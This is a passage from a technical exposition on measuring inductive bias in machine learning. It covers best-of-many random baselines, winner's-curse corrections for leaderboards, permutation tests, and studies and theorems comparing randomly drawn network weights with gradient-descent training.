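If a researcher tries 20 learners and reports the best one, the right comparison is with the best of 20 random learners. On 64 unseen strings, its expected error is about 0.38 instead of 0.5. If one random learner makes $e$ errors or fewer with probability $F(e)$, then the probability that at least one of $t$ independent random learners does so is

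$$1-\big(1-F(e)\big)^t.$$

A random learner achieves 24 errors only 3% of the time, so that result looks fairly convincing if only one learner was tested. The best of 20 random learners achieves it 46% of the time. For 16 errors, taking the best of 20 raises the probability from $3.9\times10^{-5}$ to about $7.7\times10^{-4}$, which is still 10.3 bits of surprise.

In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Yauney and Mimno (2024) calculated this baseline for language models that classify new examples after seeing a few labelled ones in the prompt. Accuracy depends heavily on which examples are in the prompt, so researchers often try many prompts and keep the best. With two classes and 100 test examples, the best of ten random guessers has an expected accuracy of 57.5%. With 1,000 test examples, it would take more than 10,000 guessers to reach the same expected accuracy.

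They tested six models of about seven billion weights on 16 tasks, with one, two or four examples in the prompt. They usually tried 200 prompts for each of the 288 combinations of model, task and number of examples. The best prompt beat the ordinary baseline in 255 combinations, but in 56 of those, or 22%, it did not beat the best of the same number of random guessers. Most of these failures came from a few tasks, such as identifying languages and recognising logical fallacies.

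The stronger baseline also gave fewer false predictions of success on new data. Yauney and Mimno chose the best prompt on three quarters of each data set and tested it on the rest, where it beat chance 73% of the time. The ordinary baseline correctly predicted whether it would in 82% of cases, compared with 79% for the stronger one, but only because it predicted success nearly every time and success was common. They also re-examined published results for much better models and found that only 3% to 10% of the results above chance failed to beat the stronger baseline.

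This baseline assumes that the guessers are independent. Two hundred prompts for the same model tend to produce similar mistakes, so they offer fewer chances to get lucky than 200 independent guessers. A model that falls short of the stronger baseline may therefore still be better than chance. The Bonferroni correction is simpler. It multiplies the probability that a single learner would score as well by luck by the number of learners tried. It is valid no matter how similar the learners are, though it is often too strict. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses it when choosing the best of 49 layers of a language model, which lowers the significance threshold from the usual 0.05 to about 0.001.

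Some of the winner's lead is usually real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the rest. If the selection data are fresh, the best of $K$ candidates overstates its true advantage on average by

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal variables. For 20 random learners on 64 strings, $h^2$ is zero, $\sigma$ is 0.0625 and $\kappa_{20}$ is about 1.87. The product is 0.117, which is the drop from 0.5 to 0.38. If half of the variance came from real differences, half of the winner's lead over the average would be real.

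The cleanest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of inputs and measure its error on another. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) did this with public rankings of language models in *SOTA or Luck?*, ranking the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The winners' scores were off by 2.38 percentage points on average, and a statistical correction reduced this to 0.73. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they estimate that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 new records on that benchmark in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that.

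All of these corrections except rescoring need the number of attempts, which researchers often don't report. Yauney and Mimno looked at 20 conference papers from 2023 on in-context learning. Three stated that they reported the best result over several prompts, and only one of those gave how many times it had used the test examples. Companies can also make attempts in private. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Meta tested 27 variants this way on the Chatbot Arena ranking before releasing Llama 4.

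### Baselines for simpler explanations

A learner can beat the uniform random learner by a wide margin just by preferring the more common label or copying the label of the most similar training string. We can check for this by running those simple rules on the same tasks. The table gives the rules' expected errors on unseen strings when 64 of the 128 seven-bit strings are in training.

| Learner | Target: copy the fourth bit | Target: parity | Target: 1 only if the first three bits are all 1 |
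|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random learner | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always the more common training label | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Label of the nearest training string | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Almost every unseen string has a training string that differs from it in one bit. For the first target, copying that string's label gives the wrong answer only if the fourth bit differs, which happens one time in seven. On parity, changing one bit always changes the label, so the nearest neighbour's label is almost always wrong.

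A network that made six errors on the third target would be 6.5 standard deviations below the random learner's mean. But the majority rule makes about eight errors on that target and the nearest-neighbour rule about seven, so the network's result is no evidence that it learned anything more sophisticated than these rules. The nearest-neighbour check is especially important when test inputs closely resemble training inputs, as neighbouring frames of a video do. Removing exact duplicates leaves these similar inputs in place.

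The majority problem also occurs in real studies. *Evaluating the Feasibility of Inferring Dietary Behavior Change Receptivity from Egocentric Images* (2026) tests whether pictures of the places where people eat can predict their answers to questions about changing their diet. On one question with five possible answers, the method was right 30.0% of the time, compared with 22.5% for random guessing and 39.3% for always giving the most common answer. The method beat both baselines on four of the six questions.

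A learner can lose to the majority rule and still make use of its inputs. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), a study of emotion recognition in speech, adds a random guesser that gives each answer as often as the model does. In the earlier example, 90% of inputs belong to class 0 and a network has an error of 12%. If the network also answers 0 in 90% of cases, a random guesser that answers 0 equally often is right with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. The network is right 88% of the time, so its answers depend usefully on the inputs, even though always answering 0 would be right 90% of the time.

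Label permutation is a more general check. We shuffle the labels among the inputs, train the same learner on the shuffled data, measure its error on held-out inputs and repeat this many times. Shuffling keeps the inputs, the number of labels in each class and the learner, but destroys any connection between inputs and labels. The uniform random learner baseline instead removes the learner's bias and keeps the task unchanged. If $r$ of $k$ shuffles give a result at least as good as the real one, we report a p-value of $(r+1)/(k+1)$.

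Permuting the labels accounts for effects that the binomial formula misses. For example, when the shuffled labels have equally many zeros and ones, the majority rule should be compared with 0.54 rather than 0.5. But we have to retrain the learner for every shuffle, which is rarely practical for large networks.

Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, studied this test together with a second one that shuffles the values of each feature among inputs of the same class. The second test checks whether a classifier uses combinations of features. A classifier that does equally well after the shuffle could not have relied on them. If the target copies the fourth bit, the shuffle leaves that bit unchanged in every input, because all inputs in a class have the same fourth bit. If the label is 1 when the last two bits are equal, each bit alone carries no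 information about the label, and the shuffle makes the two classes indistinguishable.

A permutation test still needs a correction for selection when several learners are tested. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) used 10,000 shuffles to check whether simple classifiers could exploit surface cues in its test material. One of the twelve classifiers had a p-value of 0.0089, which rose to 0.11 after correction for the twelve tests and so is weak evidence.

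### Which bias is at work

Beating all these baselines on fresh tasks shows that a learner has a bias that suits the source of the tasks and goes beyond the simple rules tested, but it doesn't identify that bias. Boopathy and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their measure has the same limitation, since very different designs can reach the same error and so provide the same number of bits. They also found that some vision transformers beat convolutional networks on ImageNet, and so provide more bits, although transformers arguably build in fewer restrictions.

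To find out which bias a learner has, we can test it on targets where the candidate biases lead to different errors. Parity is a better target than copying the fourth bit for separating a preference for short programs from a preference for giving similar strings the same label. Both preferences do well on copying the fourth bit, whereas a short program computes parity but the nearest-neighbour rule errs on almost every unseen string. We can also change the suspected bias while keeping the rest of the learner as constant as possible, as Mingard and colleagues did with the weight scale, and see whether the error changes on the targets where that bias should matter.

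## Random weights instead of random functions: experiments from 2021 to 2026

A network's inductive bias can come from its architecture (its layers, connections and activation functions) or from the way gradient descent trains it. Guess and Check separates the two by leaving out gradient descent. It redraws all of a network's weights at random until the network labels every training example correctly, then returns that network. Chiang and colleagues (2022) introduced the name in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. Guess and Check is a Gibbs learner whose prior over functions comes from the random weights.

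### Why random weights do not give random functions

Drawing every weight uniformly makes some functions more likely than others. The smallest useful example is a perceptron with two input bits, which outputs 1 if $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b>0$ and 0 otherwise. We draw $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ uniformly between −1 and 1. There are 16 functions of two bits, and a short calculation gives the probability of each.

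| Functions | How many | Probability of each, random weights | Probability of each, random functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0, always 1 | 2 | 27.1% | 6.25% |
| "Both bits are 1" and its opposite | 2 | 2.1% | 6.25% |
| "Exactly one bit is 1" and its opposite | 2 | 0 | 6.25% |
| The other functions | 10 | 4.2% | 6.25% |

Many different weights produce a constant function, because it is enough for $b$ to outweigh the other two weights. The function "both bits are 1" requires $b$ to be negative enough to cancel each weight alone but not their sum, and few draws meet this condition.

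If the training set contains the inputs 00, 01 and 10, all with the label 1, two functions fit: "always 1" and "not both bits are 1". The uniform random learner picks either with equal probability, but Guess and Check returns "always 1" in 13 cases out of 14. Guess and Check is therefore much more likely than the random learner to be right if the target is "always 1", and much less likely if the target is the other function.

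Doubling the range of all three numbers would change nothing, since only the sign of the sum matters. Similarly, in a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive number leaves every label unchanged. This invariance became important in the dispute over Chiang and colleagues' results.

The expected number of draws is one divided by the probability that a random network fits the training data. For random functions with two classes and $n$ examples, the expected number is $2^n$, which is 65,536 draws for 16 examples and 4.3 billion for 32. With ten classes, 30 examples would take $10^{30}$ draws.

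Networks that generalise take fewer draws to find. Each additional example multiplies the probability of a fit by the share of networks fitting the earlier examples that also get the new one right. If that share is 83%, the expected number of draws grows by a factor of 1.2, compared with 2 for random functions. But with few examples, random networks can also do worse than random functions. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, point out that random networks may tend to give every input the same label. The perceptron above labels 00 as 0 and 11 as 1 in only 15% of draws, compared with 25% for random functions.

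### Dividing the credit

We can now compare three learners that all fit the training data exactly: random functions, random weights and the trained network. The improvement of the trained network on the uniform random learner splits into two parts:

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{C}\Big)-\mathrm{err}_{\text{trained}}=\underbrace{\Big(1-\frac{1}{C}\Big)-\mathrm{err}_{\text{weights}}}_{\text{architecture}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{err}_{\text{weights}}-\mathrm{err}_{\text{trained}}}_{\text{training}}.$$

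Either part can be negative. The first part also depends on how we draw the weights. For the tanh networks described earlier, a larger weight scale weakens the simplicity bias even when the architecture stays the same.

Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that most of the weight space that fits the training data also generalises well. If so, the second part should be small. The perceptron shows that the hypothesis can hold for one target and fail for another. With the same three training examples, 13/14 of the fitting weight space generalises to the unseen input if the target is "always 1", but only 1/14 if it is "not both bits are 1". Because of this dependence on the target, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) object in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* to treating volume as a basic explanation. They see the volume effect as a consequence of simplicity bias, which makes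 some functions take up more of the weight space than others whatever the target is.

### Gradient descent as an approximate random draw

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made an early comparison on real images in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020; published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2021). They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 images for training and 100 others for testing. They repeated this a million times from new random weights and counted how often training produced each of the $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible labellings of the test images.

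Guess and Check would never find random weights that fit 10,000 images, so the researchers approximated the randomly weighted network by an infinitely wide one. The outputs of an infinitely wide network follow a Gaussian distribution, and the researchers could sample directly from the part of it that agrees with the training labels.

The average error was 1.61% for random weights and 1.88% for stochastic gradient descent, while random functions would have had an error of 50%. Architecture thus accounts for about 48 percentage points of the reduction in error, and training made the result very slightly worse. The two learners returned largely the same functions. A few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability for each, and the 913 labellings that appeared in both samples covered 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws. Training did slightly better on a different dataset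 of 301 radar measurements of the ionosphere, with an error of 4.59% compared with 5.41% for random weights.

Mingard and colleagues concluded that gradient descent behaves approximately like a random draw from the weights that fit the data, and that it is not the main source of inductive bias. Peleg and Hein object that the approximation needs infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks.

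The random learner in this experiment was also more selective than Guess and Check. For the error rates above, the researchers labelled the two classes −1 and 1 and required outputs close to these numbers on the training images. Guess and Check requires only the right sign, so it also accepts networks that get some images right by a tiny margin, and these may generalise worse. The researchers also estimated probabilities under this weaker requirement, using a rougher approximation, and still found a strong correlation with the results of training.

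### Random draws from real networks

Chiang and colleagues avoided the infinite-width approximation by randomly drawing the weights of small networks until the networks fitted a few images. According to Peleg and Hein, Chiang's group drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, then compared these random networks with trained networks that had the same training loss after a normalisation. The test errors were similar. Chiang's group inferred that good generalisation comes mainly from the architecture and that the bias of gradient descent is secondary.

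If the architecture is responsible, the result should change with the architecture. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Neural Redshift*. They drew random weights for many architectures, evaluated each network on a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting function. One measure was the average frequency of the sine waves that make up the function, which is low for a smooth function and high for one that changes rapidly.

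Almost all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or weight scale. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight scale. Adding units to a layer did not affect complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low even in deep networks, and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, removed the influence of the weight scale. The bias towards simple functions therefore comes from certain popular components rather than from neural networks in general.

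Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its output is a weighted sum of sine waves with fixed frequencies, and with random weights it looks like white noise. They call this network an "unbiased learner", but it isn't the uniform random learner, because it draws the strengths of the waves at random rather than the function itself. They reproduced Chiang and colleagues' result with a different loss function but couldn't with this network. Gradient descent can fit this network to training data, but the network is practically useless, so gradient descent can't supply all of the necessary bias on its own.

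The architecture's contribution can also hurt generalization. Teney and colleagues trained networks to classify lists of whole numbers by the remainder when their sum is divided by 10, 7 or 4. The label changes more rapidly with the sum for smaller divisors. A ReLU network learned the rule for 10, but for 7 and 4 it fitted the training data perfectly and failed on new lists. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three rules if their preferred complexity was set high enough.

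### The objection from better training

Peleg and Hein repeated Chiang and colleagues' experiment and found that its unusually large starting weights had put gradient descent at a disadvantage. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and collected 2,000 networks that fit them for each method. With weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, the average test accuracy was 82.8% for Guess and Check and 83.6% for gradient descent. When training started from the much smaller weights standard in practice, gradient descent reached 96.3%. Guess and Check did not improve with smaller weights, because the weight scale does not affect the labels these networks assign.

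The scale of the initial weights affects training because gradient descent minimizes the loss, not the number of misclassified images. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once the network classifies all 16 images correctly. The gradient is then almost zero and training practically stops, even though some images are still close to the boundary between the classes. With smaller initial weights, gradient descent continues to move the boundary away from the images.

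Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent starting from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already fitted every training image, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost all cases. Weights that generalise as well as the trained ones must therefore take up only a small part of the weight space that fits the training data, at least with so few examples.

Chiang and colleagues had also claimed that wider networks have a larger volume of good solutions. Whether this holds depends on how one normalises the loss. Multiplying the weights of a ReLU network that fits the training data by a large number drives its loss towards zero without changing any predicted label, so the raw loss is a poor measure of how well the network separates the classes. Chiang and colleagues therefore divided the output by the product of the sizes of the weight matrices. Peleg and Hein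 argue that this product poorly estimates how fast the output changes with the input, and that it distorts comparisons between networks of different widths. They instead divided by the steepest slope of the output at any training or test image. Among networks with the same loss, the accuracy of Guess and Check rises with width under Chiang and colleagues' normalisation and falls under Peleg and Hein's.

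They therefore based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy, which needs no normalisation. They tested three architectures on pairs of classes from the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs, with at most 32 training images. Making the networks wider improved the accuracy of gradient descent but barely changed that of Guess and Check, so the benefit of width comes from training. Making them deeper lowered the accuracy of Guess and Check, while that of gradient descent either fell too or stayed the same. They attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, but only for small training sets.

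On the 16 images, accuracy rises from 50% for random functions to 82.8% for random weights and 96.3% for trained networks. By this measure, the architecture contributes more than training, 33 percentage points against 13.5. But training also has a substantial effect, since it removes nearly four fifths of the errors that remain with random weights.

### Estimates with more data

Physicists have found results closer to the volume hypothesis by estimating volumes instead of sampling random weights until some fit the training data. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, defines entropy as the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test error. For a small network that learned to separate points on spirals, the volume at very low training loss was largest where test accuracy was very high.

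Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended this to four tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025). They used molecular dynamics, a technique for simulating the motion of particles, to estimate how much of the weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. According to the journal version (npj Artificial Intelligence, April 2026), the states with the most volume generally outperform those that stochastic gradient descent reaches. The advantage is larger in narrow networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough. This fits Peleg and Hein's finding that width helps gradient descent but not random draws.

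*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* suggests that the two groups disagree because Yang and colleagues used far more training data. Yang and colleagues also looked at weights with a low training loss, whereas Guess and Check accepts any weights that make no training errors. Unless the weights can simply grow, a network must get the examples right by a clear margin to reach a low loss, and Peleg and Hein found that trained networks with larger margins also generalised better. The stricter low-loss condition may therefore explain some of the disagreement.

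Networks with equal test accuracy can still respond differently to noisy data. *The Grokked Illusion (2026)* compares sampled networks with networks trained by AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, on arithmetic with remainders. Both kinds generalised perfectly at first. After memorising additional noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75%.

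### Counting networks with the Wang-Landau method

Pakman and colleagues tested whether the size of the training set explains the disagreement. They studied ten-class problems with 30, 300 and 600 training images, where Guess and Check is infeasible. Each weight in their networks is either +1 or −1, so the volume of weight space can be measured by counting networks. Their smallest design, the base model, has one convolutional layer, two further layers and 75,958 weights. It allows $2^{75{,}958}$ networks, a number with almost 23,000 digits.

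Let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of networks that label $A$ training images and $Q$ test images correctly. If we knew $g$ for networks that fit all training images, we could find the most common test accuracy among them. The Wang-Landau method, which physicists developed in 2001 to count the states of a physical system at each energy, estimates $g$ with a random walk.

1. Set the estimate of $g$ to 1 for every pair $(A,Q)$, set a factor $f$ to $e\approx2.718$, and start from some network.
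2. Propose a new network by flipping a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine. Calculate its accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$.
3. Move to the new network with probability $\min\big(1,\ g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\big)$. Otherwise stay.
4. Multiply the estimate of $g$ for the current pair by $f$, and add one to a count of visits to that pair.
5. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, reset the counts and replace $f$ by its square root.
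6. Repeat until $f$ is almost exactly 1.

The rule in the third step steers the walk away from common accuracies. If one pair contains a thousand times as many networks as its neighbour, an ordinary random walk would spend a thousand times as long there. If the estimates are correct, the rule accepts only one in a thousand proposed moves from the neighbour into the larger pair, and the walk spends the same time in both. If the estimate for a pair is too low, the walk visits it too often, and the fourth step corrects this by raising the estimate. The corrections start large and shrink with $f$, so the estimates settle.

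To save time, the researchers counted only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a ten-percentage-point range around the peak. They also split this range into overlapping parts, each with its own random walk, and swapped networks between neighbouring walks. The longest run still took 645 hours, almost four weeks, with nearly a billion proposals per walk.

They then trained the same designs by gradient descent using BinaryConnect, a standard method for binary weights. The table gives the test accuracy in percent for random weights, gradient descent on the whole training set at once, and stochastic gradient descent on small batches. The figure for random weights is the peak of the estimated distribution. The counts fall off so quickly on both sides that a random draw would almost certainly land near this peak. The wider model has twice as many units in one layer,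 and the deeper model has a second convolutional layer. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

| Images and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
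| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

With ten classes, random functions would reach 10% accuracy at every training set size. The base model's improvement over that baseline on MNIST, in percentage points, therefore breaks down by source as follows.

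| Training examples | Random functions | Random weights | Gradient descent | Architecture adds | Training adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 18.5 | 30.2 |
| 300 | 10 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 56.6 | 16.6 |
| 600 | 10 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 65.0 | 13.5 |

Training contributes more than the architecture with 30 examples, but with 600 the architecture provides more than four fifths of the gain. Although the random weights come from the same distribution in every row, the architecture's contribution grows because more examples rule out more of the networks that generalise badly, as in the survival formula for Gibbs learners.

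Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the training set grows, which would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues. It shrinks mostly between 30 and 300 examples. From 300 to 600, the advantage of full gradient descent falls in five of the six rows but rises from 8.3 to 12.6 points for the deeper model on MNIST. The advantage of stochastic gradient descent rises in three of the six. Many of these changes are no larger than the variation between training runs.

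The trend also depends on whether we compare the difference in accuracy or the ratio of error rates. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the difference between two learners that both improve must eventually shrink. For the base model on MNIST, random weights make 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio rises from 30 to 600 examples for all three networks on MNIST and falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Random weights therefore catch up by both measures only on Fashion-MNIST.

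Gradient descent did better than random weights in all 36 comparisons, whereas Yang and colleagues generally found that the states with the most volume did better. To reconcile the two results, we have to assume that the trend continues well beyond 600 examples.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, give some reason to expect random weights to improve with more data. They trained networks on different amounts of data and then measured how far they could move each network's weights in random directions before its loss on a small part of the data became too high. Networks trained on all of MNIST also fit a small subset of it, and they generalise far better than networks trained on that subset alone, but the region of suitable weights around them is much smaller. As data are added, nearly all regions shrink, and those around networks that generalise badly shrink faster.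 However, the method measures the region around one solution at a time, so it can't determine the total volume of good solutions, which may be spread over many small regions. (Fan and colleagues also use "volume hypothesis" for a different claim, that gradient descent tends to find large regions of low training loss.)

The measured advantage of trained networks over random ones also depends on how well the researchers train. For the base model on MNIST with 600 examples, full gradient descent beats random weights by 13.5 points, while stochastic gradient descent beats them by only 6.7. Peleg and Hein's correction of the starting weights had a similar effect. A small gap between random and trained networks is therefore weak evidence for the volume hypothesis unless someone has tried to train the networks well.

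Pakman and colleagues stress that their networks are not models of large-scale training. The largest has about 152,000 weights, and 600 images are 1% of the MNIST training set. Binary weights are a more serious restriction, because they have no scale to vary, and gradient descent can't change them in small steps without a workaround such as BinaryConnect. They can also change how learning depends on the amount of data, as with the binary perceptron, whose error drops suddenly to zero. The figures in the table may therefore not hold for networks with continuous weights.

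## What has been proved about random networks that fit the data, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, researchers have also proved theorems about Guess and Check, including some for networks too large to run it on. Most of these proofs use the number of random draws to bound the error.

### From the number of draws to the error

If a random network fits the training data with probability $p$, Guess and Check tries about $1/p$ networks before it finds one that fits. It draws them independently of the data, so we can treat the list of networks as fixed in advance, with the data determining only where the search stops. The returned network therefore comes from a class of about $1/p$ networks, and the bound for finite classes gives an error of order $\ln(1/p)/m$ for $m$ training examples.

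Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, turned this into a theorem. Since $p$ varies with the training set, they use $\tilde p$ instead, the probability that a random network computes the target function. The target fits every training set, so the search rarely takes much more than $1/\tilde p$ draws. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the returned network has an error below

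$$\frac{\ln(1/\tilde p)+3\ln(2/\delta)}{m}.$$

Suppose a random network computes the target with probability $2^{-100}$. Guess and Check would take about $10^{30}$ draws, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 69. With $\delta=0.05$, the error bound is 8% for 1,000 examples and 0.8% for 10,000. With two classes, the uniform random learner fits $m$ examples with probability $p=2^{-m}$, so $\ln(1/p)/m$ is always 0.69, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate of random guessing.

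### Counting the copies of a small network

The bound is useful only if $\tilde p$ is fairly large. Any particular setting of the weights in a big network is extremely unlikely, but many settings can compute the same function. Buzaglo and colleagues assume that a small network, the teacher, computes the target, and they count how often the larger network, the student, contains this teacher.

Suppose the teacher has 20 inputs, three hidden units and one output, and the student has 200 hidden units. Neither has bias terms, and every weight is −1, 0 or 1. The student has 4,200 weights, and we can copy the teacher into it as follows.

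1. Give three of the student's hidden units the same incoming weights as the teacher's units. This fixes 60 weights.
2. Give them the same outgoing weights, which fixes three more.
3. Set the outgoing weights of the other 197 units to zero.
4. Choose the 3,940 incoming weights of those 197 units freely, since nothing these units compute reaches the output.

Only 260 weights are fixed, so the student contains at least $3^{3940}$ copies of the teacher, and a random draw is one of them with probability at least $3^{-260}$. In general, with $d_0$ inputs, $d^*$ hidden units in the teacher, $d$ in the student and $Q$ possible values per weight,

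$$\tilde p\ \geq\ Q^{-(d_0d^*+d)}.$$

The table gives the resulting bounds for 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$. The last column is the finite-class bound.

| Hidden units in the student | Weights | Fixed weights | Bound for a random fitting student | Bound for every fitting student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 420 | 80 | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| 200 | 4,200 | 260 | 3.0% | 46% |
| 2,000 | 42,000 | 2,060 | 23% | over 100% |

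(The count is conservative, because the three copied units could be any three of the 200. If the teacher's units are all different and all affect the output, there are about 7.9 million ways to place them, which lowers the 3.0% to 2.8%.)

A second version of the theorem is about volume. For the student with 200 units, it implies that fewer than one in $10^{51}$ of the weight settings that fit the data have an error of 10% or more, except on a similarly tiny fraction of training sets. This proves the volume hypothesis for targets with a small teacher. It doesn't prove that gradient descent avoids the bad settings, because gradient descent can end up in an exponentially small part of the fitting weights, as it did with the linear classifiers described earlier, where this helped.

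In deeper networks, silencing a surplus unit requires fixing more weights, because its weights to every teacher unit in the next layer must be zero. If two neighbouring layers have 1,000 units each and the teacher has ten in each, copying the teacher fixes about 10,000 of the million weights between them. Buzaglo and colleagues therefore also study networks in which each unit has a scaling factor for its incoming signal, similar to the normalisation common in practice. Setting this factor and the unit's bias to zero silences the unit, provided the activation function maps zero to zero. This reduces the number of fixed values to about 2,100.

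Random weights favour simple functions because of the free weights. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with programs written as strings of a fixed number of bits, where the computer ignores everything after the first end marker. A program that takes up ten bits, including the marker, occurs in one out of every $2^{10}$ uniformly random strings, however long the strings are. If we instead list every valid program once, without the ignored bits, and pick uniformly from the list, short programs lose this advantage.

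Nobody knows whether small teachers exist for real tasks. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small they would have to be for the bound to match the test errors of two image classifiers on ImageNet. For ResNet18 (30% error), the teacher could have an eighth of the channels in each layer, or about 241,000 weights. For ResNet50 (25% error), it could have a twentieth, or about 159,000 weights. These figures are rough because the theorem is for two classes and ImageNet has 1,000. The researchers couldn't check whether such teachers exist, because training a narrow network may fail to find the right weights even if they exist.

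In *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*, Dziugaite and Roy (2025) gave a shorter proof of the theorem, extended it to Gibbs learners that make some training errors, and proposed measuring a data set's complexity by the size of the smallest adequate teacher. If this size grows as a power of the accuracy required, their bound on the error falls as a power of the number of examples, much like the error curves measured for real networks. From this comparison, they concluded that the teachers for standard benchmarks can't be too small. This holds only if random networks do no better than trained ones, since the measured curves come from trained networks.

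### Random formulas

Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, extends the argument beyond neural networks to Boolean formulas, which combine input bits and their negations with AND and OR. He notes that the vast majority of functions that agree with the target on the training data agree with it only at chance level elsewhere, so a uniform random learner would usually do no better than chance there. He calls this true but misleading, because in practice people construct a function at random rather than choose one at random.

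His learner draws a random tree with a very large number of branching points. It labels each branching point AND or OR with equal probability and puts a random input bit or its negation at each end. It repeats this until the resulting formula fits the data. If the smallest formula for the target has $L$ operations and there are $n$ input bits, a random tree computes the target with probability at least

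$$\frac14\left(\frac{1}{8n}\right)^{L},$$

a result Berchenko takes from earlier work on random trees. The learner therefore finds a fit after about $4(8n)^L$ attempts at most. A function that is right on less than a share $a$ of all inputs fits $m$ random examples with probability below $a^m$. Multiplying this by the number of attempts gives an upper bound on the probability of returning such a function, up to a constant:

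$$a^m(8n)^{L}.$$

This goes to zero as $m$ grows if $L$ is small enough compared with $m/\ln n$.

Berchenko gives the example of a million black-and-white images of 784 pixels each, for which he says the target may need on the order of 350,000 operations. That estimate is too high, because with the same numbers the inequality above allows at most about 79,000 operations for better-than-chance accuracy and about 12,000 for 90% accuracy. These limits still allow a large class of targets, but nobody has shown that so few operations are enough to recognise objects in images.

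### Noisy labels

If some training labels are wrong, a learner that interpolates has to reproduce the errors, and no small teacher fits the data. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) proved in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* that a random network that fits such data can still generalize fairly well. Their networks have weights of 0 or 1 and units that output only 0 or 1. Each label comes from the teacher and then flips with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the input.

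As the training set grows, the error of a random network that fits the noisy labels approaches

$$2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon),$$

measured against equally noisy new labels. With 10% of labels flipped, this is 18%, while the teacher itself has an error of 10%. Measured against the correct labels, the random network's error is 10%, so it goes wrong on new inputs about as often as the noise did in training. Copying the label of the nearest training example is known to behave similarly, with roughly twice the lowest possible error. Harel and colleagues call this tempered overfitting, because the noise does harm but doesn't ruin the result.

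The proof builds a substitute for the teacher by adding a second small network that memorises which training labels were flipped. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 flips, a list of the flips takes about 4,700 bits. The proof shows that a network can store such a list in about as many binary weights as the list has bits, plus terms that matter less as the data grow. Two more layers combine the second network's output with the teacher's, changing the label wherever there was a flip.

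If we ignore the smaller terms, a random network fits the data with probability at least about $2^{-4700}$. This bounds the error at about 28%, even if the noise depends on the inputs. For independent noise, a more careful analysis of how much information the network contains about its training set gives the exact limit of 18%.

The theorem requires at least 16 layers. The width must exceed $m^{3/4}$ times a power of $\log m$, where $m$ is the number of examples, but the total number of units must be small compared with $m$. For 10,000 examples, $m^{3/4}$ is already 1,000 units per layer, so 16 layers would have at least 16,000 units. The theorem therefore applies only to very large data sets, and Harel and colleagues acknowledge that the required depth and width may be impractical for real ones.

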